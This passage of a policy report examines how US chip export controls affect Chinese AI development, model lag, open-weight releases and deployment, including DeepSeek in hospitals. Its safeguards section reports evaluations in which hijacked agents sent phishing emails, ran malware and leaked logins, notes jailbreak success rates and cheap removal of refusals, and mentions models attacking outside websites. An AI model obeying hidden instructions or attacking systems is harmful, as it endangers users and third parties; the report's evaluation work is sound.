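Many AI chips may not be in the 32 codes. Hayakawa classifies graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, under a code for computer parts that Bonnet and colleagues' main analysis doesn't include. Taiwan's exports to China under that code rose after the US restricted Nvidia's best chips in August 2022. Hayakawa thinks this was because Nvidia could still legally sell the slower A800 and H800 there.

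The best study of the supply link measures the chip industry well and is good evidence that controls redirect trade in chipmaking machines. But it measures AI chips poorly, so it shows little more than the direction of the controls' effect on the computing power that reaches Chinese AI developers. Hayakawa's result for Taiwan suggests that even this direction was doubtful in the first year.

### How suppliers and customers rearranged themselves

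Other researchers have followed individual companies, which shows who stopped selling to whom. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, matched the Chinese organisations on three BIS lists with a commercial database of supplier relationships. They compared American suppliers that had a customer on the lists with similar suppliers that sold to China but had no listed customers, over the three years before and after the listing.

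The suppliers dropped their listed customers, as intended. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China, although no rule required them to. A supplier can be liable if its customer passes restricted goods to a listed firm, and it may also fear that another of its customers will be listed next.

American suppliers did not find new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for this. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% in the weeks after a listing, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value across the 156 suppliers. Their revenue later fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%.

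The listed Chinese firms found new suppliers within China, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-US companies that already sold to them earned more revenue. But the database counts relationships rather than goods, so a Chinese supplier of a mediocre chip counts as much as the American supplier of a better one. It also relies on company filings, websites and news reports, which rarely mention smugglers.

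Japanese suppliers behaved differently from the American ones. *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025) used customs data for individual firms and found that exports to Chinese companies on the Entity List fell, but that the affected Japanese firms then sold more to Chinese companies that were not on it. Export records can't show whether these buyers wanted the goods for themselves or passed them on. *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers' Exports* (Hayakawa and Ito, 2025) found that 17 major Japanese suppliers of Huawei cut their exports to China in 2020 and later sold more at home and elsewhere in Asia, which the American suppliers had failed to do.

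Broad trade statistics can also miss the effects of export controls, as the restrictions on Huawei show. *Supply Chain Decoupling* (Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura, 2024) found no clear break in Japan's trade with China across whole sectors, only effects in narrow product categories. According to Hayakawa's summary of the results, Japanese exports of advanced products for making smartphones fell after the US extended its rules on Huawei to foreign-made goods in 2020. Exports of chipmaking inputs rose after the US listed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, although the researchers had expected a fall. Kimura later wrote in RIETI's *A New Phase of the U.S.-China Trade War* that the effects on industries as a whole were minimal.

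That is consistent with a control working as intended, since its drafters meant it to affect only a narrow range of goods. It also means that an analyst who looks at total trade will usually conclude that the control had no effect.

### What the records miss

Customs data list where an exporter says the goods are going. If a trader in Singapore buys chips and smuggles them into China, the records show a legal export to Singapore but not the later shipment to China. Bonnet and colleagues cite a report that US authorities were investigating whether intermediaries in Singapore had stockpiled Nvidia chips to resell to China.

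Bonnet and colleagues also looked for signs of diversion in the trade with Southeast Asia. American exports of controlled chips to the region did not change significantly after the controls. Other countries' exports of controlled equipment to the region rose by roughly 20% to 35%, so some machines may have reached China that way. But the study did not track where the goods went next, and new factories in Vietnam or Malaysia could also explain the increase. The chip result does not rule out diversion, because a few thousand smuggled AI chips could matter a great deal to one developer and still be too few to notice in the monthly total for all chips.

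Estimating the number of smuggled chips therefore requires other evidence. An analyst can get a minimum by adding up the chips in court cases and seizures, which leave out undetected smuggling. Subtracting the chips known to be in a country's data centres from the number it imported gives a maximum. If a country imports 50,000 chips and its known data centres hold 30,000, smugglers may have taken up to 20,000, although some of those are probably in warehouses or uncounted data centres. The range between these limits is bound to be wide, and any central estimate depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

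The think tank CSIS accepts that front companies and grey markets help China get round the controls. Its *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to a co-author of *Securing Technological Leadership*, argues that the remedy is to work with allies to close off non-US sources as well. The equipment figures support this diagnosis, since the rise in Chinese purchases came from the EU and Japan. But the announcement of allied controls seems to have set off a rush to buy before they took effect, which makes the remedy look less promising.

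Remote access causes a different error. When a Chinese company rents H200s in Malaysia, no chip enters China, and the records correctly show an export to Malaysia. A researcher who treats exports to China as the supply available to Chinese developers will then overestimate the effect of the controls. The error could be large, because remote access provided 24% of China's AI computing power by the Institute for Progress estimate mentioned earlier.

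### When China refuses the chips

The target country's government can also restrict supply. In 2026, after BIS had eased its licensing policy for the H200, China reportedly blocked imports of the chip, even though US licences reportedly covered 879,000 of them.

A plausible motive is to keep demand for Chinese chips high, so that Huawei and others can afford to improve them. If the block held, the licences hardly changed the supply of chips.

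The block also suggests that removing a control may not reverse its effects. Before 2022, Chinese developers bought Nvidia's best chips freely. After several years of US restrictions, the Chinese government had a domestic industry to protect and good reason to doubt that American supplies would last.

### First responses to the November 2026 rule

The rule on remote access is too recent for any trade data to exist. The earliest evidence is lawyers' advice and what people in the Chinese industry expect.

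Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that data centres screen their customers' owners, contractually ban use by restricted companies, and reserve the right to suspend service. It also suggests that lenders make violations grounds for default. This law firm's advice goes well beyond applying for a licence above 12 million TPP. If data centres follow it, many will probably turn away Chinese customers below the threshold, much as American suppliers dropped Chinese customers who weren't on any list. The rule would then reduce supply by more than its text requires.

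In China, the venture capitalist Bob Chen said the new rule and American firms' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* also quotes Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, who expected acute pressure on model training and data centre construction. Companies that build applications were less worried. Jia Zijian, founder of the education firm Inspired AI, said few of them train their own models, and those that do don't need the most powerful chips.

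These forecasts come from people with a stake in the outcome, who made them early in the rule's 90-day transition period. Chinese developers had begun turning to domestic chips before the rule, so it is hard to attribute the shift to the rule alone. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. Executives at Alibaba and Tencent told investors they expected Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic hardware.

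## How scarce chips change the models that are built and released

A developer that can't get the chips it wants may delay its next model or train a smaller one. It may also look for methods that need fewer chips, or publish the model's weights so that users can run it on their own hardware. Export controls could therefore make Chinese models less capable, but also more efficient and more likely to have open weights.

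### Why fewer chips mean a delay

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a developer with half the chips needs roughly twice as long to do them. More capable models generally take more operations, but the number needed to reach a given capability falls over time as researchers find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion operations to train, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which took less than a sixth as many but scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests).

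A simple formula connects a shortage of chips to a delay:

lag = *T* × log₂ *R*

*R* is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's. *T* is the time effective computing power takes to double. Effective computing power is the chips' computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. For example, if the leader has four times the follower's computing power, which is two doublings, and each doubling takes six months, the follower reaches each capability a year after the leader. If better methods cut the doubling time to three months, the same shortage delays the follower by only six months.

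An export control can postpone a given capability but probably can't prevent it while methods keep improving. But the follower doesn't catch up with the leader, because the leader applies the better methods to more chips. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, similarly told the national-security news site The Cipher Brief that the frontier needs ever more computing power, while any fixed level of capability needs less and less.

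The formula assumes that both developers know the same methods and that *R* stays constant, but *R* depends partly on the rules. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that the best controlled Nvidia chip was 23.6 times as fast as the best uncontrolled one. They estimated that easing US policy could shrink this to 3.54 times, although China's block on the H200 would have undone much of the change. If a threshold stays fixed, the gap widens again, because the speed of Nvidia's top chips, at a precision widely used for AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. A developer can partly compensate by buying more slower chips, so these ratios overstate the difference in total computing power.

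### How far behind the models are

The main estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

| Source | Models | Tests | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
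| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, from mathematics to cyber | About 8 months |

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

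AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier. In the main simulated network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns against extending either result to other capabilities.

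Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated eight months, using a set of benchmarks that included two DeepSeek could not have trained on. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, so its four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

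The lag also differs greatly between skills. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in cyberattacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

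Even the direction of the trend is unclear. Epoch AI's average rose from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four in early 2026, while AISI's fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven.

### What the controls added to the gap

Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. Suppose they are seven months behind now. The controls account for one month of that gap if the models would have been six months behind anyway, and for all seven if they would have been level.

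Chinese developers would probably have had fewer chips than their American rivals even under free trade, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026). Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and the main Chinese ones about $102 billion. But the controls may have caused part of this spending gap, since companies have little reason to build data centres they can't fill with chips. FDD (2025), an advocacy think tank that defends the controls, says Chinese founders have named export controls as the main constraint on their progress, ahead of money and engineers.

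China has an advantage in talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and 80,000 Hours says a growing number stay to work. The controls could reverse this trend. In Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (2026), a Shanghai investor says engineers might follow the computing power abroad.

Distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers, may matter more than either. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. The 13 months fit the formula if effective computing power doubles about every three months. The estimate for distillation is harder to judge. If the institute subtracted the measured gap from the predicted one, the difference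 would include everything else that helps Chinese developers, such as better engineering.

The companies disagree about how much distillation took place. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has said Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

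The American companies improved their defences against distillation at about the time BIS restricted remote access, so the two effects are hard to separate. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the defences were partly responsible and that the new rule could push the release into 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

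Moonshot is a clearer case because it trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. According to the same newspaper, it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The forecast comes from an anonymous insider, and Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe.

For China as a whole, the formula gives a much smaller delay. Losing all remote access, which provides about 24% of the country's AI computing power, would raise *R* from 16 to about 21. That would add a little over one month to the lag, if the figure of 16 counts rented chips as China's. Some observers expect more. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a gap of up to nine months.

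Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot depends on rented chips. Comparing how the intervals between their releases change after November 2026 could eventually help researchers estimate the rule's effect. But there are only a handful of such companies, and Tencent has told analysts that its own training will slow down too, so its releases would be a poor guide to what happens without the rule.

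So far, the evidence for a delay only partly meets the middle standard. Developers with more computing power generally build more capable models, which is a measured association. But the claim that the controls have caused a delay of any particular number of months is still a plausible story.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Some critics argue that the controls have sped up Chinese innovation. When an input becomes scarce, firms have more reason to find ways to use less of it, an effect economists call induced innovation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are working around the hardware limits, and cites DeepSeek's memory savings and use of synthetic (machine-made) data. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts see efficiency as part of the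 explanation for China's progress, along with the distillation that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of.

DeepSeek is a disputed example. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) says DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips. The Cipher Brief says it made up for the chips' weaknesses by optimising the flow of data between them. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips to comply with the 2022 rule, so the rule very probably influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. It is less clear that the rule made them more inventive overall, because efficient training saves money for any developer. FDD also disputes the account of the hardware, saying DeepSeek's main models relied on older Nvidia chips bought before the controls or on chips rented abroad.

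The evidence about companies in general is better. In *Export controls and innovation performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied publicly traded Chinese firms that BIS had put on the Entity List. They used propensity score matching to pair each blacklisted firm with others that looked about equally likely to be blacklisted, then compared how the two groups changed. Innovation increased at the blacklisted firms and spread to the rest of their industries. The effect was strong among firms that had relied heavily on American imports, as the theory predicts.

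Bonnet and colleagues cite this result alongside their own finding that the controls redirected trade, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about AI. First, matching balances only the characteristics that researchers observe, and BIS may have listed firms because it knew they were about to make progress. Second, Anwar and colleagues examined government grants as one mechanism. If the Chinese state gave blacklisted firms more money for research, that money alone might have raised innovation.

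*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more convincing evidence by comparing goods covered by a 2007 US rule, which restricted exports with military uses to China, with goods that officials had narrowly left out. Chinese firms affected by the rule increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. Patents outside the restricted technologies also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms did more than copy what they could no longer buy. But this rule was older and narrower, and sanctions can also hurt innovation, for instance by ending collaborations with American inventors.

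Anwar and colleagues also found that innovation fell at the American suppliers. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of such harm in the research spending, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading chip companies from the US and allied countries. Both results could be correct if innovation fell mainly at smaller suppliers.

For AI itself, Jin and colleagues counted research papers on topics such as compressing models and training with less memory. They measured how far the difference between Chinese and American contributions had moved since the third quarter of 2022:

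change = (China now − US now) − (China then − US then)

Jin and colleagues measure the gap between Chinese and American contributions on efficiency. The gap widened after the export controls, which they interpret as a shift of emphasis towards efficiency. But the measure uses numbers of contributions rather than shares. If Chinese contributions on efficiency grew from 1,000 to 2,000 and American ones from 1,000 to 1,500, the measure would rise by 500, even with no change in efficiency's share of each country's AI research. Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese AI research as a whole was growing faster than American research. The measure counts each author separately, so larger research teams would raise it too.

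Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough comparison of a Chinese and an American model trained with almost equal amounts of computation. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight, came out eleven days apart in the summer of 2025. The Chinese model scored 145.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the American one 140.8, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it was giving away. Alibaba may also have used distillation, or training on another model's outputs, which makes a developer look efficient because the computation used to train the other model isn't counted.

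Price comparisons are similarly unclear. AISI estimated that a long test run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI instead compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

Even if scarcity produces better methods, American developers can use them too. If DeepSeek publishes a technique that halves the computing power needed for a given result, everyone's effective computing power doubles and the ratio between China and the US stays the same. Only methods that Chinese developers keep secret would narrow the gap, and they publish many of theirs. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek's engineering was impressive but that developers at the frontier need both efficiency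 and computing power. He described DeepSeek as a fast follower, which adapts what others have already achieved.

This reply is about the race between the two countries. But a method that lets everyone reach a dangerous capability with half the chips matters for safety whichever country is ahead, and it would shorten the delay that the controls were meant to create.

Liu and colleagues come close to the highest standard of evidence for the effect of an earlier control on research spending and patents. The claim that the chip controls made AI models more efficient is plausible, but only a weak association supports it. The evidence is the example of DeepSeek and counts of papers, which don't separate a shift toward efficiency research from overall growth in research.

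### Whether the controls lead to more open models

Developers need chips to run a model as well as to train it, and serving more users takes more chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that the controls haven't stopped Chinese laboratories from building competitive models but may make it harder to deploy them at scale. A developer without enough chips to serve its model widely can publish the weights so that users can run it on chips they obtain themselves.

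Jin and colleagues emphasise demand. If Chinese companies fear losing access to foreign AI systems, a model that they can run and modify themselves becomes more valuable. Huawei set a precedent when it developed an open operating system after US restrictions cut it off from parts of Google's Android.

To test the idea, the researchers used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code in collections called repositories. Programmers can make a personal copy of someone else's repository, called a fork, to work on. The researchers counted forks per repository in the five weeks around each of four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and further controls in December 2024. They compared repositories related to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, with other repositories. They also compared Chinese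 activity with American activity.

Forks of LLM repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the Chinese series, or about one extra fork a week for every 7 repositories. In the American series they rose by 0.012, or about one for every 83. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted computing power, which supports the view that the controls caused it.

However, this measure is based on forks, which show that someone copied code, while the claim is about developers publishing models. On publication, Jin and colleagues show only that the number of Chinese open models grew rapidly after 2022.

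They also had to guess where the programmers were, so they assigned forks made up to hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese series includes the European working day and the morning in New York. It also covers 18 hours, while the American series covers 6, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in the Chinese series. The actual ratio is about twelve, so the unequal hours probably don't explain the whole difference, but they make its size unreliable.

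The choice of events raises further doubts. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chip factories, so it is a poor test of what export controls do. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, and the publicity could have drawn programmers to LLM repositories regardless of US policy. Jin and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 1% of the data, which limits the influence of a single popular repository but not of a general rise in interest.

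Existing growth could also explain the result. The study measures changes from the week before each event, so a series that was already growing would rise afterwards even if the event had no effect. The comparison with other repositories allows for a general increase in Chinese programming, but Chinese interest in LLMs may have been growing faster than American interest.

The Chinese government was also promoting open source before the chip controls. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open collaboration, and its 2021 five-year plan made open source part of national digital policy. Policies that old can't easily explain a jump in a particular week, so they do little to weaken the GitHub result. But they could explain much of the growth in published models over several years, which matters more for safety.

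Developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A newcomer that gives its model away can win users and outside programmers from an established rival, and those programmers often improve the model. When Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases with 1,792 versions adapted by others, the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals. Chip scarcity isn't necessary for open release, since American companies with plenty of chips also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b and Google with Gemma 4. Scarcity isn't enough to cause open release either, since Alibaba, under the same controls as other Chinese developers, kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max model private.

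The GitHub study found an association between US policy and the copying of AI code. It is well designed, but its measurements are doubtful. The policy could plausibly also lead to more open models, but the study doesn't show this, and chip scarcity could have the opposite effect. China's smaller laboratories lose money and have to keep raising more. If chips become more expensive, some of them may stop giving away their best models and start charging for access.

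## From released models to use in each sector and to harm

How a published model affects safety depends on its safeguards, who uses it and what they use it for. Government testers have measured the safeguards of several Chinese models. Only rough figures exist for who uses these models, and very little is known about the harm that follows.

### How well the safeguards work

Most of the published tests come from CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. BIS is too, so the same department restricts chip exports to China and assesses Chinese models. When CAISI reported on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

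The department therefore has an interest in unflattering results, but CAISI has published favourable ones too. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but its 2026 price comparison mostly favoured DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives some support to CAISI's capability results. It puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, much as CAISI did.

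The safeguard tests cover agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material a model handles for its user, such as an email, and the model follows them. In jailbreaking, someone words a request so that the model answers something it should refuse.

| Chinese model and date of report | Main comparison models | Hijacking | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
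| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | Answered 94% when jailbroken (US models: 8%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | No result given | No result given |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 to 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | No publicly available attack succeeded | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no tasks that involved building an attack |
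| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | No result given | Attempted the cyberattacks that testers set |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the 2025 evaluation. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio of 12 doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since it could come from success rates of 12% and 1% or of 60% and 5%.

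GLM-5.2 did much better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it withstood the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks in every combination of four malicious tasks and three routes of attack. When CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers to malicious requests less detailed. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American models did.

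UK AISI and CAISI focused on what Kimi K3 could do in a cyberattack. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to build working attacks from known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

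These scores understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker compared with American models. To measure full ability, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are filters that run alongside a model. The public gets those models with the filters on. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can run it without filters.

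In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American models' filters on and added none to the Chinese models. The results fairly reflect what an organisation gets if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers without adding protection, but they are a poor measure of how much effort each developer put into safety training. CAISI also treats its results as a lower bound on the potential for misuse, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), in a report introduced by their Republican chairmen, estimate that removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

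### Whether trade measures changed the safeguards

None of these tests shows that the chip controls weakened anyone's safeguards. GLM-5.2 is evidence against a simple version of that idea. Its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), is on the Entity List, yet the model resisted attacks better than other Chinese developers' models.

Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by the launch date, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. It also noted that China's binding rules mainly govern applications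 and don't require developers to publish risk assessments. The lack of a requirement would explain the low figure even without a chip shortage.

A Chinese trade measure is more closely connected to safeguards. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced offensive abilities, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. Leaving attack material out of the training data may protect an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because removing refusals doesn't give a model skills it never learned.

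The timing suggests that the proposal influenced these companies, but they had other reasons to be careful. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their models had attacked outside websites. Z.ai had already announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

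### Who uses the models

The usual measure of adoption is downloads from sites where developers share models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open models by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. It also found that among new derivatives, which are versions that other people adapt from a published model, the share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

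However, download counts don't measure how much a model is used. An automated testing system might download the same model hundreds of times, while a company can serve a million customers from a single download. The software company Anysphere based the model behind its popular programming tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That may have taken only one download, and many of the programmers who use Cursor probably don't know where its model came from. The House committees point out that companies can adapt and rename a model, then include it in other products without disclosing its origin.

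Low download counts are also hard to interpret. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. CAISI concluded that few people had adopted it, which may be right, but the count leaves out anyone who used the model through Moonshot's own service.

OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different models, has data closer to actual use. It counts tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Among open models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

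OpenRouter's data leaves out models that companies run on their own servers, so the House committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" Chinese models' popularity. But the data also leaves out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from an American developer, so it could just as easily overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

Researchers usually name the models they use in their papers, which makes model use in science easier to count. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% of papers that used only one family of models, against 1.9% for Google's Gemma and 0.7% for gpt-oss. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight models in these papers. Qwen's 22.0% was about half of all open-weight use, so Chinese open-weight models appeared in roughly 27% of these papers. Researchers often need to inspect or modify a model, so a bank or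 hospital might choose differently.

Companies that use a model with weak safeguards can add their own protections, so wide use of the model doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. Uren finds this reassuring and calls the committees' account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy". But a company's description of its own precautions is weak evidence that they work, and smaller firms may not have any.

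### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek's models quickly and publicly, so researchers know more about this sector than most. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of them. The first was on 10 February 2025, and within a month 33 hospitals had 37 deployments between them.

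Hospitals had practical reasons to choose an open-weight model. They disclosed how they ran DeepSeek in 37 of the 58 deployments, and all 37 were private installations, which keep patient records inside the hospital. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (2025), Chang, Xu and Wei, three neurosurgeons at a Beijing hospital, emphasise privacy and low cost. According to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, proprietary models that run in their developers' clouds typically can't meet the requirement to keep medical data local.

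Many hospitals planned to use DeepSeek for more than paperwork. Of the 58 deployments, 35 were for help with diagnosis, 23 for recommending treatment or medication, 29 for clinical documentation and 28 for appointments. Some deployments had more than one use.

Hospitals disclosed little about safety checks. They clearly stated that they had assessed the model beforehand for only 21 deployments. They reported results for 13 but never explained the method. For five, they mentioned risks and ways to deal with them.

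Research on DeepSeek's clinical performance lagged behind its use in hospitals. Only two studies came out before April 2025, by which time dozens of deployments were running. Jiang and colleagues eventually found 27 studies, but none had tested a model as a hospital had installed it. Most used simulated patients, and the median number of cases was 21. If a model makes a dangerous error in one case out of 50, a test on 21 cases has about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

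Thirteen of the 27 studies reported inappropriate recommendations as a risk, but only one of the 58 hospital disclosures did. Hospitals may have had better results than the researchers, but they also have a reason to publish good news.

CAISI's findings on DeepSeek have limited relevance to medical use. The jailbreak results are little help in judging the model's diagnoses, because a doctor who asks about a rash isn't trying to get round its refusals, and the patient needs the answer to be right. Hijacking would be a danger if a hospital let the model act on incoming documents, for example to change appointments. All 26 deployments that named a version used R1, and the earliest must have used the original R1, which CAISI found less secure than R1-0528.

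The path from the chip controls to a patient has five links, with very uneven evidence:

| Link | Evidence | Shown or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule to DeepSeek's chips | Nvidia designed the H800 to fit the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek reported training on it | Shown, although a think tank disputes which chips DeepSeek mainly used |
| Chips to the published R1 model | DeepSeek might have built and published a similar model with better chips | Inferred |
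| Published model to hospital | Hospitals announced their deployments, most of them private | Shown |
| Hospital to treatment decisions | Hospitals stated what they planned to use the model for, but not how often doctors follow its advice | Inferred |
| Treatment decisions to harm | Simulated cases show that errors are possible | Inferred |

Even if the controls led DeepSeek to publish R1, hospitals without R1 might have used Qwen or no AI at all. OpenAI's gpt-oss wasn't an option until August 2025. R1 may also have helped patients, for example by suggesting a diagnosis that a doctor had missed, so it's unclear whether the net effect is good or bad.

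### Security teams waiting for better models

The worry is that a model spread through Chinese hospitals before anyone had checked it properly. In cybersecurity, restrictions may instead keep defenders from getting a more capable and better safeguarded model in time.

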